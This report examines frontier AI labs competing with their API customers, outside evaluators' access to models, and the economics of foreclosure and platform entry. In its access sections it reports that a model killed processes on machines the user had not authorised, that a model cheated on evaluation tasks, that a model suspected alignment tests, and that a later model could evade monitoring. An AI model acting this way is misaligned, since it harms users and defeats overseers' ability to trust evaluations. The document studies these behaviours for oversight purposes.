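# Vertical integration by frontier AI labs and outside access to their strongest models

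## What frontier labs sell, keep and let outsiders test

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT application; and Google, which makes Gemini. Frontier labs sell other businesses access to their models, and also compete with those businesses by selling finished applications to the same end users. They do not sell some of their models at all, and sell others only to organisations that the lab or a government has approved.

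Customers therefore buy from a supplier that is also a competitor. Safety testers and regulators need access to a system whose owner largely decides who gets access. Both problems arise from how a model reaches the market.

### One model from training to public sale

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale in July 2026, is a good model to follow, because OpenAI and some of its outside testers wrote about the steps in detail. (OpenAI has newer models on sale by now, GPT-6 Astra among them.)

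Only lab staff have access to a model during training. They train it on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Staff save copies along the way, some without safeguards. Anthropic calls its copy of this kind "helpful only" and uses it to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

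Staff then use the model inside the company, often before it is finished. A model that a lab uses this way and has not released is an internal model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, says that Sol significantly accelerated the company's own development work. OpenAI also monitored that work and published what it found, which is how outsiders know that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though it still did so rarely. In one case a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code.

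Third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside the lab that test its models or examine its safety practices, came next. OpenAI describes work by METR and Apollo Research, which are independent, and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government. METR (2026) received the finished model through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model, along with a version without safeguards and the raw "chain of thought", the text in which the model reasons before it answers. METR estimated how long a software task Sol could complete at about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust. AISI had the full chain of thought for Sol but not for the older models it used as a baseline, so OpenAI advises caution about some of the comparisons.

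OpenAI then released the model only to approved partners, at the request of the US government, which knew who the partners were. In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI said there was no public application or waitlist, and paying for ChatGPT did not give access. Quartz (2026) reported that federal agencies evaluated the model in the meantime and that the Trump administration then approved a broad release.

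On 9 July Sol became available to the public and to API customers, the businesses that pay to send requests to a lab's model from their own products. OpenAI still gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations broader access through separate programmes, which loosen some restrictions but keep the monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous requests.

Anthropic was worried enough about Claude Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model behaved as intended, before staff could use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank analysis, highlights Anthropic's admission in its documents that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. These behaviours suggest that a model can be risky well before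 anyone outside the lab can buy it.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In June it turned a successor into two products, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that they have the same weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Fable 5 has extra filters. The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered Fable to all users and Mythos by application. There is therefore no longer a clear answer to whether the lab has released its strongest model, since the public can buy the model but without access to all of its capabilities.

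### Competing with customers and withholding a model

Vertical integration means that one company operates at two stages of a supply chain. Anthropic sells access to Claude through its API, including to companies that make coding tools. It also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, which is built on the same models. Claude Code is a first-party application that competes with those companies' tools.

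Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that application developers paid over $37 billion for model access in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. They object to labs using control of the model to hold back competing applications, but not to labs building applications of their own.

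Vertical integration and withholding a model are separate decisions, and a lab can do either without the other. With Fable 5, Anthropic integrated without withholding. It offered the model to API customers on launch day, so companies whose coding tools compete with Claude Code could buy the same model as everyone else. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and a lab with no applications of its own could have done so for the same reason.

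The distinction affects which remedies would work. Requiring labs to treat all API customers alike would not give evaluators access to unreleased models, and a right of access for evaluators would not help a start-up whose supplier has raised its prices.

The two overlap in places, though. A lab whose engineers work with an internal model can build its applications with help that its customers cannot yet buy. Some restrictions also plausibly serve both safety and competition. Fable 5 has filters that react to requests about frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic says the filters are there for safety, because it does not want to speed up other developers who may lack its precautions. It adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and it calls the filters "competitive use safeguards" in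 one heading of the system card. Anthropic may well be sincere about safety, but rival developers lose the same help whatever its motive.

### Five ways to lack access

The difference between the models that lab staff can use and those that outsiders can use is the model access gap. The term comes from *Model access for third-parties*, an essay of mid-2026 that is mostly about safety researchers and auditors outside the labs. It leaves out governments and the general public; here the term covers them too. The essay puts the likely lag between internal and public models at three to six months, which is a guess and not a measurement. More useful is its list of five ways in which access can be missing, in what the essay takes to be decreasing order of severity:

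- The lab never releases the model, or releases it only to partners. Mythos Preview is the obvious case.
- The lab releases it late. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could buy any Claude model of that class. If AI progress is speeding up, the same delay leaves outsiders further behind each time.
- The lab sells the model with safeguards that do not bind its own staff. When Fable 5's filters react to a request in the Claude app, an older model answers instead; through the API, the default is a refusal.
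- The price or the usage limits are too much for an outsider who wants to work at the scale that staff do. OpenAI gives users of its two cheapest ChatGPT plans a smaller model and no access to Sol. Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for use until it had more computing capacity.
- Outsiders cannot retrain the model. Staff can adjust it to a task by further training, known as fine-tuning, and a customer who can only send requests cannot.

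Readers of the essay disputed parts of this ranking. Several researchers complained in the replies about safeguards, which the essay plays down on the grounds that researchers were not complaining about them. One wrote that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the filters on AI research. Another, from METR, wrote that permanent exposure to those filters would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well a model does AI research. Anthropic reports that the filters intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all customers, and people who study dangerous capabilities probably trigger them more often.

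The essay also ranks retraining last, because an outsider who wants a model's help with research can mostly do without it. One reply points out that fine-tuning and access to the model's internals matter much more for studying a model than for using it. This seems right for safety oversight, and it would move retraining some way up the list.

### What public sale gives oversight

Anyone with a credit card can test a model that is on sale. Labs sell models to make money, but a side effect is that academics, journalists and competitors can check what a lab has said about its product. The tester needs no contract beyond the ordinary terms of sale, and the lab does not choose the questions. Testing is also cheap. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so sending 1,000 questions of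 1,000 tokens each and getting back answers of 2,000 tokens each costs $88.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They call such work valuable but insufficient. It starts only after release, and it covers the version with safeguards, so testing Fable reveals little about what Mythos can do in the areas where the filters react. It can also stop suddenly. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their launch, which Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes to government directives.

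When a lab doesn't sell its strongest model, outsiders can test it only if the lab or a government lets them, and permission for one model does not carry over to the next. AISI tested Mythos 5 in the spring. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

When a lab does not sell its strongest model, the scrutiny that public sale used to provide needs a replacement. Any replacement has to specify how deeply outsiders may examine the model and whether they may also examine the company.

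### Looking into a model, and looking into a company

With black-box access, an outsider sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the outsider see everything inside the model, including its weights and the values it computes while running, and retrain it.

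Writers on auditing disagree about how much access to ask for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. The claim that results are sure to match looks too strong for current models, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. Apollo found that in 16% of samples, Sol's output included a suspicion that it was in an alignment test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for more access, because white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret its workings more thoroughly.

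Access also varies in ways other than depth. METR's access to Sol was black-box by these definitions, since everything it received from the model was text. But METR had the version without safeguards and the raw reasoning, neither of which ordinary customers get.

Testing a model shows what the model does under the tester's conditions. An audit checks a lab's models or practices against a stated claim, a standard or a law. Many claims about a company's practices cannot be checked by testing its models. To check a lab's claim that it monitors all its internal AI agents, or that nobody can copy its weights without two approvals, an auditor would need logs, documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, partly because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They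 sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

METR ran into this limit with OpenAI's Sol. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught the model misbehaving, and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. But if monitoring catches a later model misbehaving less often, either the model has improved or it has learned to avoid the monitoring. METR writes that traditional testing before release cannot determine which, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". Embedded assessments, which give evaluators employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, are an attempt to provide this.

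## Economic theory on suppliers that compete with their customers

Outside testing depends heavily on labs selling access to the public, so it matters whether selling is in a lab's interest. A lab with its own applications seems to have a reason to stop, since some of its API customers are also its competitors. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier refuses to supply such customers or supplies them on worse terms. The debate about when foreclosure is profitable starts from an argument that it is unprofitable.

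### The single monopoly profit

Suppose only one lab has a model good enough for some task. End users will pay 100 for an application that does it. The application costs 20 per user to provide, and the model costs another 30. If the lab sells the application itself and shuts everyone else out, it earns 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 per user. If it instead sells access to independent application makers, they can pay up to 80 for the model and still cover their own costs. The lab charges 80, spends 30 and again earns 50.

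The lab gains nothing by shutting out other application makers, and it can earn less. If an independent maker could provide the same application for 10, the lab could charge 90 for access and earn 60. Robert Bork and Richard Posner, of the Chicago School of antitrust, made this argument in the 1970s. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, credit it with shaping American antitrust practice in the 1980s and with forcing economists to make a sounder case against foreclosure.

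Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, make the broader argument that a platform owner has a reason to look after the businesses that build on its platform. In their example, competing game developers give each buyer of a games console games worth 100, while a games monopoly would give the buyer only 70. If the console maker takes over the games market and earns 20 per buyer there, it has to cut the price of the console by 30, leaving it 10 worse off per buyer. A platform owner may even do best to stay out of applications, because developers hesitate to enter a market where they would compete with the owner.

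Farrell and Weiser take this argument seriously but list eight ways it can fail. The most relevant to AI labs is probably the threat of future competition. Netscape's browser made Windows more useful in the short run, but it could have become a base for applications that didn't need Windows, so Microsoft set out to undermine it. An application maker with millions of users poses a similar threat to a lab, since it could move those users to another lab's model or train its own.

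Price regulation creates another exception. If a regulator capped the price of access at 50 in the example above, the lab would earn 20 from each user of an independent application and still earn 50 from each user of its own. This would give the lab a new reason to shut out the independents, which is a problem for proposals that only cap API prices. Farrell and Weiser also recognize that companies can make mistakes. In their experience, businesspeople are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product, even when the company as a whole would gain.

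### A supplier that cannot hold its price

The Chicago argument assumes that a sole supplier can collect the whole profit by selling access. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, show why the supplier may be unable to.

In a simple example, a supplier with no costs sells to two application makers whose products are interchangeable. The market price is 12 minus the total number of units sold. The most the supplier can earn is 36, by selling 6 units, so it offers each maker 3 units for 18. Once the second maker has signed, however, the supplier and the first maker can secretly agree on 4.5 units instead. The market price then drops to 4.5. The first maker takes in 20.25, which leaves more for it and the supplier to share, while the second takes in 13.5 on units that cost it 18. The second maker anticipates this and refuses to pay 18. Under Hart and Tirole's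 assumptions, each maker buys 4 units and the supplier earns 32. With five makers, it would earn 20.

The supplier can solve the problem by buying one of the makers. Any sale to the other maker would then lower its own subsidiary's profits, so the supplier sells 6 units through the subsidiary and none to the competitor, and earns the full 36. End users pay 6 instead of 4. Rey and Tirole describe this as protecting a monopoly rather than extending it, and they expect the motive to be stronger when there are more application makers and their products are more alike.

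Rey and Tirole report some experimental support from a 2001 laboratory study in which people played the supplier and the buyers. Output stayed near the monopoly level when offers were public or when the supplier owned a buyer, and was often higher when offers were secret. But without integration, the players shared profits more evenly than the theory predicts.

Much of this may not apply to AI. The supplier has trouble keeping its price up because its deals are secret. If its offers were public, it could do so without foreclosing anyone. Frontier labs publish their API prices, although large customers may negotiate terms that their competitors never see.

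In the model, the popular remedy of requiring a supplier to offer all customers the same terms would stop the supplier from making secret deals, and so help it charge the monopoly price. Rey and Tirole call such a rule misguided in this setting. Their example has no rival supplier and no in-house application, so the conclusion doesn't transfer directly to labs, but it is a reason not to assume that treating API customers equally must lower prices.

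Two other results from Hart and Tirole fit the labs more closely. In the first, the integrated firm faces a less efficient rival supplier. It no longer cuts its competitor off, because the competitor would just buy from the rival supplier. Instead, it offers the competitor the same amount the rival supplier would, at a slightly lower price. If quality works like quantity here, a lab would sell outsiders a model about as good as the next lab's best and keep anything better for itself.

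The second result is that when capacity is short, an integrated supplier channels what it has to its own subsidiary, and other buyers go without. Computing power is scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A lab that serves its own application first during a shortage leaves less capacity for API customers, whether or not it means to harm them.

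### Two suppliers and a rival's costs

In *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), Ordover, Saloner and Salop found that foreclosure can arise even when there is a second supplier. Suppose a lab with its own application announces that it will sell access to a competing application only at a high price. A second lab then faces less competition for that customer and raises its price. The competing application becomes more expensive to run, and the first lab's application gains users.

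The integrated lab's announcement that it will hold out is not credible, because once the other lab has raised its price, the integrated lab can undercut it slightly and take the sale. Ordover and his co-authors replied in 1992 with a version of the model in which the labs bid the price down in an open auction and the integrated lab drops out early. Choi and Yi (1996), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment*, object that the customer could ask for sealed bids instead, which would bring the price back down to cost.

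Choi and Yi describe a different mechanism that doesn't require a promise. An integrated supplier may invest less in cutting its own costs, because lower costs would also reduce what its competitor pays for the input. This works in their model when suppliers' margins are small. It seems an unlikely strategy for a frontier lab, because the lab would have to let its own model fall behind other labs' models to keep a customer's costs up.

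A second lab still does not guarantee cheap access. In the model in Schutz (2010), several integrated firms compete to sell an identical input, yet its price can stay above cost, especially when competition between applications is fierce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are integrated in this sense.

### When refusal pays

A simple calculation, known as vertical arithmetic, brings much of this together. Let *a* be the lab's margin (price minus cost) on each user who reaches its model through someone else's application. Let *m* be its margin on each user of its own application, counting the model and the application together. If the lab cuts off an application maker, some share *s* of that maker's users will move to the lab's own application. The lab loses *a* on every user and gains *m* on the share who move, so refusal pays when *s* × *m* is greater than *a*, or

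*s* > *a* / *m*.

With an access margin of 4 and an application margin of 12, the threshold is one third. If the application maker has 100 users, cutting it off costs the lab 400. If 40 of those users move to the lab's application, the lab gains 480 and comes out 80 ahead. If only 25 move, it gains 300 and comes out 100 behind. In the Chicago example, both margins were 50, so the threshold was 100% and every user would have to move for the lab to break even.

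An equally good rival lab lowers *s*, because the application maker can switch models and keep most of its users. If only 10 of the 100 move to the first lab's application, refusal brings in 120 and costs 400. But competition from the rival also pushes down the price of access. Should the access margin fall from 4 to 1, the threshold drops to about 8%, and the same 10 users make refusal slightly profitable. Competition between labs therefore protects application makers only if switching is easy enough to offset the thinner margin on access. (The rival may squeeze the application margin too, which would raise the threshold again.)

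In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed business leaders and found that companies tend to use several AI providers at once, probably because they are wary of lock-in. Farronato sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, which she joined after the data collection, and the other authors have advised technology firms including Microsoft. A company that already uses several providers can easily switch away from one, but it may also have the lab's own application installed already, so moving its staff there takes little effort.

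A lab can also disadvantage competitors without refusing them access. Farrell and Weiser note that a platform owner can bias its interfaces, its prices or the timing of new releases. Suppose a lab gives its own application a new model a month early, causing 10 of a competitor's 100 users to leave. As with outright refusal, the lab profits if more than a third of those 10 switch to its application. If 5 do, the lab gains 60, loses 40 and keeps its margin on the competitor's other 90 users.

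The calculation covers only one period and one customer. The economists Fumagalli and Motta show that a supplier may refuse to supply a customer, accepting a loss now, to eliminate a competitor later. That would matter most when the customer is an application maker that might one day train its own models. But customers who see another customer cut off may leave before it happens to them, which gives the supplier a reason not to refuse. Rey and Tirole think a fear of this kind helps explain why AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1995, when the regional phone companies that bought from it were about to become its competitors.

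### Keeping the best model for the lab's own products

In July 2026 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz applied similar reasoning to the labs' strongest models in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in Big Technology. He argued that whether a lab should sell access to its best model depends on the size of its lead. If one or two labs are far ahead of everyone else, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are roughly level, they should make their money from applications. A lab with a narrow lead may do best to keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older models. He placed OpenAI and Anthropic in this last group.

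The Chicago argument applies to the first case. In the second, selling access earns little, as Kantrowitz says, but withholding the model would also earn little because customers could get an equivalent elsewhere. A lab in that position would build applications and keep selling access.

His case for the narrow lead is stronger. The next-best model limits what a lab can charge for access, which keeps *a* low, while an application built on the better model may still attract many users. The case also fits Hart and Tirole's result about a less efficient rival. Kantrowitz worries that withholding would "demolish" a lab's API revenue, but the lab would probably keep much of that revenue if it kept selling a slightly older model, as Hart and Tirole's result suggests.

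Many API customers, however, don't compete with the lab. Suppose 30 of every 100 users come through competing coding tools, such as Cursor, and 70 through banks and other companies that use the model in their own systems. With the margins above, withholding the model from everyone costs the lab 400. If 20 of the 30 move to the lab's application and none of the 70 do, the lab gains 240, which leaves it 160 worse off. Cutting off only the coding tools would cost 120 and bring in the same 240, leaving the lab 120 better off. Selling an older model would reduce the losses in both cases, but with these numbers, a lab that wanted to hurt its competitors would do better to withhold the model only from them than from everyone.

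Kantrowitz says the scenario may be unlikely but thinks financial pressure could bring it about. Anthropic shows little sign of that pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose. By his reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. To tell whether withholding access would be profitable, one needs the separate margins on access and on applications, not just total revenue.

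Kantrowitz also quotes a denial from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said of the company's best AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". He raised the concern again in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His statements are consistent, and OpenAI did put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale that July. But the statements don't bind the company, and a lab that planned to withhold its next model would also have reason to make them. A long-term supply contract would be better evidence that customers will keep their access.

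A lab may also withhold a model for reasons unrelated to applications. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using its models to build better models, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Computing power that serves customers isn't available for that research. So a strong internal model is weak evidence of foreclosure, even if application makers are worse off without access to it.

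### Customers who do not compete

None of these economic models includes a safety evaluator, so applying them to one is an inference. An evaluator that buys access to an AI model is a very small customer and has no competing application. Its *s* is zero, and the lab gains nothing by excluding it. But if the lab withholds a model to favour its own applications, the evaluator loses access along with the other outside customers.

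The lab has little reason to count that loss, because an evaluator's test questions bring in almost no revenue, however valuable the answers are to the public. In Farrell and Weiser's account, a platform owner treats application makers well because good applications raise the price it can charge. A lab might likewise want to let evaluators in if business customers paid more for a model that had been independently tested. But customers will pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves, and much of the harm that evaluators look for would fall on people who never bought the model. An internal model has no customers to pay for the testing.

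## Measured effects when platform owners enter their users' markets

Other suppliers competed with their customers before AI labs did. Amazon sells goods on its website alongside outside sellers, Apple and Google publish apps that compete with others in their app stores, and Intel has entered markets for products that work with its processors. Economists have used these cases to measure what happens when a platform owner enters a market that businesses on its platform already serve.

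Most of the studies compare how much businesses changed after the platform owner entered their market with how much similar businesses changed in markets it didn't enter. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed alike without the entry. Nobody can observe whether they would have, and owners don't choose markets at random, so this assumption is usually the weakest part of a study.

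### Which markets the owner picks

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013, in categories such as toys, electronics and sports goods. Ten months later Amazon was selling 4,852 of them itself, about 3%. It was more likely to start selling products with higher sales, higher prices and better reviews. The odds that it did so were 25% higher for a product rated above 4 stars than for one with no rating.

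Amazon was less likely to start selling a product itself when sellers had to answer many customer questions about it. Zhu and Liu treat those answers as an investment in selling on Amazon. They suggest that Amazon may want sellers to keep making that effort or may want to avoid making it itself, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

These findings don't prove that Amazon mined its sellers' private data. Sales ranks and reviews are public, so Amazon's purchasing staff could have found the same products by browsing the site. Amazon had more information about products that it stored and shipped for sellers, yet its odds of entry were about 8% lower for these, other things equal. It already earned fees on them, so it had less to gain from selling them itself, which fits the vertical arithmetic of access margins.

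Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel did not believe it could enter every market around its processors, so it needed other companies to do so. Those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze them once they had invested, and Intel used its internal structure and processes to reassure them. According to Gawer and Henderson's 2005 working paper, Intel tried to commit to making money in the markets it entered, but not too much. This field study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much extra investment the reassurance produced.

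Zhu and Liu think investment explains the contrast. A company that builds devices for Intel's chips often has to spend heavily on work that is useless elsewhere, while an Amazon seller needs little more than an account and a product page. Intel therefore had more to lose by scaring companies away.

### How the affected businesses respond

Zhu and Liu found that when Amazon started selling a product that other sellers already offered on its site, those sellers cut the number of products they listed there by 24.1% relative to unaffected sellers. The study matched each product that Amazon started selling with a similar one that it did not, then compared 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones. The affected sellers were also 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering the matched product, although more than 40% of sellers in each group did so.

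Shoppers benefited when Amazon entered its sellers' markets. Shipping cost $1.84 less on average, prices were about the same, and demand for the products rose. Zhu and Liu acknowledge that some of the increase may have come from Amazon displaying its own offers more prominently.

Zhu and Liu could match only on characteristics they had recorded. They calculate that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of entry by between 30% and more than 100%, depending on the outcome, to eliminate their product-level results. For the seller results, they had only two snapshots, so they could not check whether the affected sellers were already shrinking before Amazon arrived.

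Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied how Android developers responded to the threat of Google entering their markets. When Apple added a flashlight, a podcast app or Guided Access (which locks a device to a single app) to the iPhone, Android developers had reason to expect Google to follow. Wen and Zhu compared apps exposed to this threat with other apps in the same category. Innovation on the threatened apps fell by 5.1% and their prices rose by 1.8%. The developers shifted their effort elsewhere, updating their other apps 4% more and releasing 3% to 10% more new ones.

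Wen and Zhu point out that the drop in innovation on threatened apps may have been a good thing, since many of those apps did much the same job. Developers of popular threatened apps instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%. But the study covers only three kinds of simple app, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Apple's move may also have directly hurt Android developers who sold an iPhone version of the same app.

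A study of actual entry found a large increase in innovation. Google released its Photos app in May 2015, and Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months on either side. The chance that a photography app would get a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps. The starting point was only about 1%, so the increase was enormous. (The abstract of the 2018 version calls it a 9.6% increase in likelihood, which sounds much smaller.)

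Foerderer and colleagues attribute the additional updates to the attention that Google drew to photography apps. Those apps received more reviews after Google Photos launched, and the extra reviews accounted for a little over a third of the gap in updates between the two groups. Their ratings did not fall, which counts against the idea that developers were rushing to respond to harm from a better product. The evidence for the attention effect is only suggestive, because updates can also prompt users to write reviews. A program classified updates as major by looking for words such as "new" and "feature" in developers' notes. Anything else that changed for photography apps that summer would also look like an effect of Google Photos.

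*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), the broadest and newest study, examined 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 on which Apple released an app, or added a feature to the iPhone's operating system, that competed with apps in its store. The title is developers' slang for this practice, after Apple's Sherlock search tool, which took over the functions of an outside app called Watson. Leyden identified close competitors from the text of app descriptions and compared them with Google Play apps that did the same job.

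After Apple entered a market, the number of new apps fell by about 22% on average. Leyden found no average change in how many apps left the market or in how often established apps got updates. New apps became significantly rarer in 64% of the markets and significantly more common in 9%, while exits rose in some markets and fell in others.

Leyden also reports that established apps switched from free to paid, mainly where Apple had built its feature into the operating system. This result looks doubtful. In the study's summary tables, every app in the three markets Apple entered in September 2017 is listed as free for the nine months before entry, and 59% to 69% are listed as paid afterwards. In the five markets Apple entered in September 2016, every app is listed as free throughout. In markets Apple entered from June 2018 onwards, the share of free apps hardly changes. The simplest explanation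 is that the data contain no prices from before about September 2017. If so, the apparent switch reflects the date when price recording began, and it would look like an effect of Apple's entry as long as paid apps are more common in Apple's store than in Google's. This problem does not affect the 22% fall in new apps, which is based on the number of apps.

The study covers only nine months after each entry. It also lacks reliable figures for downloads or revenue, so it cannot show how much income developers lost.

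### Why the results point in different directions

The difference between a threatened entry and an actual launch may explain why innovation fell in one study and rose in the other. Android developers who expected Google to copy them could foresee losing users but got no publicity. The launch of Google Photos brought both competition and publicity. Major newspapers covered it, and the app had 100 million monthly users within five months. Google had also largely stayed out of such markets until then, so developers had less reason to expect it to enter again. But photo editors also have much more room for improvement than flashlight apps, and comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of a threat.

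The attention that a platform owner's entry brings to a market does not help all developers equally. The published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* finds the effect strongest for larger and more diversified developers. In Leyden's data, the number of user ratings, a rough measure of demand, grew faster after Apple's entry for apps moderately similar to Apple's product, but the estimated effect is negative for the most similar apps.

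*Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's launches had positive effects on developers and encouraged innovation. This seems to contradict Leyden, but both findings could be true if a launch brings existing apps more users while leading new developers to build something else.

A business's response also depends on where else it can sell. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) found that when Apple released its Files app in 2017, developers who sold only through Apple's store put more effort into their affected apps, while those who also sold through Google Play shifted effort there. The Amazon sellers may also have shifted to other platforms. Zhu and Liu counted only listings on Amazon, so a seller who moved half its range to eBay would look the same in their data as one whose business had halved.

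### Favouring the owner's products

In most of these cases the affected businesses could still use the platform. Amazon's ranking of search results comes closest to foreclosure in this research, because a seller on the tenth page can still list products but reaches almost no shoppers.

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record a panel of shoppers' searches and the results they saw. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives sponsored products.

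Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons that such data miss, so a higher rank might be deserved. Waldfogel (2024), *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, partly addresses this problem by tracking rankings over time, using more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that restricts a company from favouring its own products. Shortly afterwards, the ranking advantage of Amazon's products fell from 30 positions to 20, while other major brands stayed where they were. The products are unlikely to have become worse that quickly, so Amazon probably chose to give them at least part of their earlier advantage.

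Amazon's reason for changing its rankings is less clear. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company over its search results in the same month, as Waldfogel notes, and the rankings also changed outside Europe, so European law or the lawsuit may have caused the change.

A platform that favours its own products can hurt its sellers without hurting shoppers. In a later field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*) hid Amazon's brands from people shopping on the site. The shoppers switched to similar products and did not search harder. Using a model based on the experiment, Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing the brands would make shoppers worse off, by more than 10% in some categories, and that moving the brands down the search results would bring no benefit. These results cover only shoppers and products already on sale,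 so they do not show whether sellers would develop better products if they expected fairer treatment.

### How far this carries over to AI labs

These studies measure outcomes such as prices, updates, listings and search positions. None measures safety or oversight, and none covers an AI lab. They offer some guidance on what may happen to API customers, but none on what happens to evaluators.

These studies also mostly measure competition from a platform owner that keeps serving its rivals, much as Anthropic sells Fable 5 to other makers of coding tools while offering Claude Code. A lab that cuts those companies off or keeps its best model from them is a different case, and would presumably do more damage.

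API customers depend less on the labs to reach users than Amazon's sellers depend on Amazon to reach shoppers. Amazon's website had 175 million visits in March 2015, against 122 million for eBay, and a seller who left gave up access to those shoppers. A company that builds on a lab's model usually has its own users and can keep them when it changes models. The search-ranking results therefore apply least to AI labs, unless people start finding other companies' tools mainly through the labs' own chat applications.

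Switching suppliers helps a customer less when every good supplier is also a competitor. A coding-tool company that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI still buys from a company with its own coding tool. Platform owners also copy each other. Wen and Zhu identified 31 cases in which Apple competed with its developers, and Google entered the same kind of market in 84% of them. If labs behave similarly, the ability to switch protects a customer against a price rise or a cut-off, but not against competition from the labs' applications.

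For this reason, the fall in new apps that Leyden found seems the result most likely to apply to AI labs. Anyone thinking of starting a coding-tool company has to expect competition from several labs, whichever model the company uses. Companies whose products need a lot of specialist knowledge may be safer, if labs avoid costly work as Amazon seems to have done. Labs are less likely to treat companies as gently as Intel treated its partners, because a product that runs on any lab's model involves little investment tied to one lab.

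A lab can also learn from its customers' usage. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi describe a platform owner as having near-complete information about the products on its platform, including their code and purchase histories. A lab sees less, since it does not normally handle its customers' sales. But requests to its models pass through its systems, so it can see which uses are growing and, unless a contract or technical measure prevents it, what the requests contain. Only the lab and the customer can see API traffic, whereas anyone can look up a product's sales rank on Amazon, so a lab could have a bigger head start over other entrants than Amazon had.

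Leyden cites a 2025 model by Choi, Kim and Mukherjee in which a platform owner banned from using such data raises its fees, which can leave consumers worse off. AI labs under a similar ban could raise their API prices.

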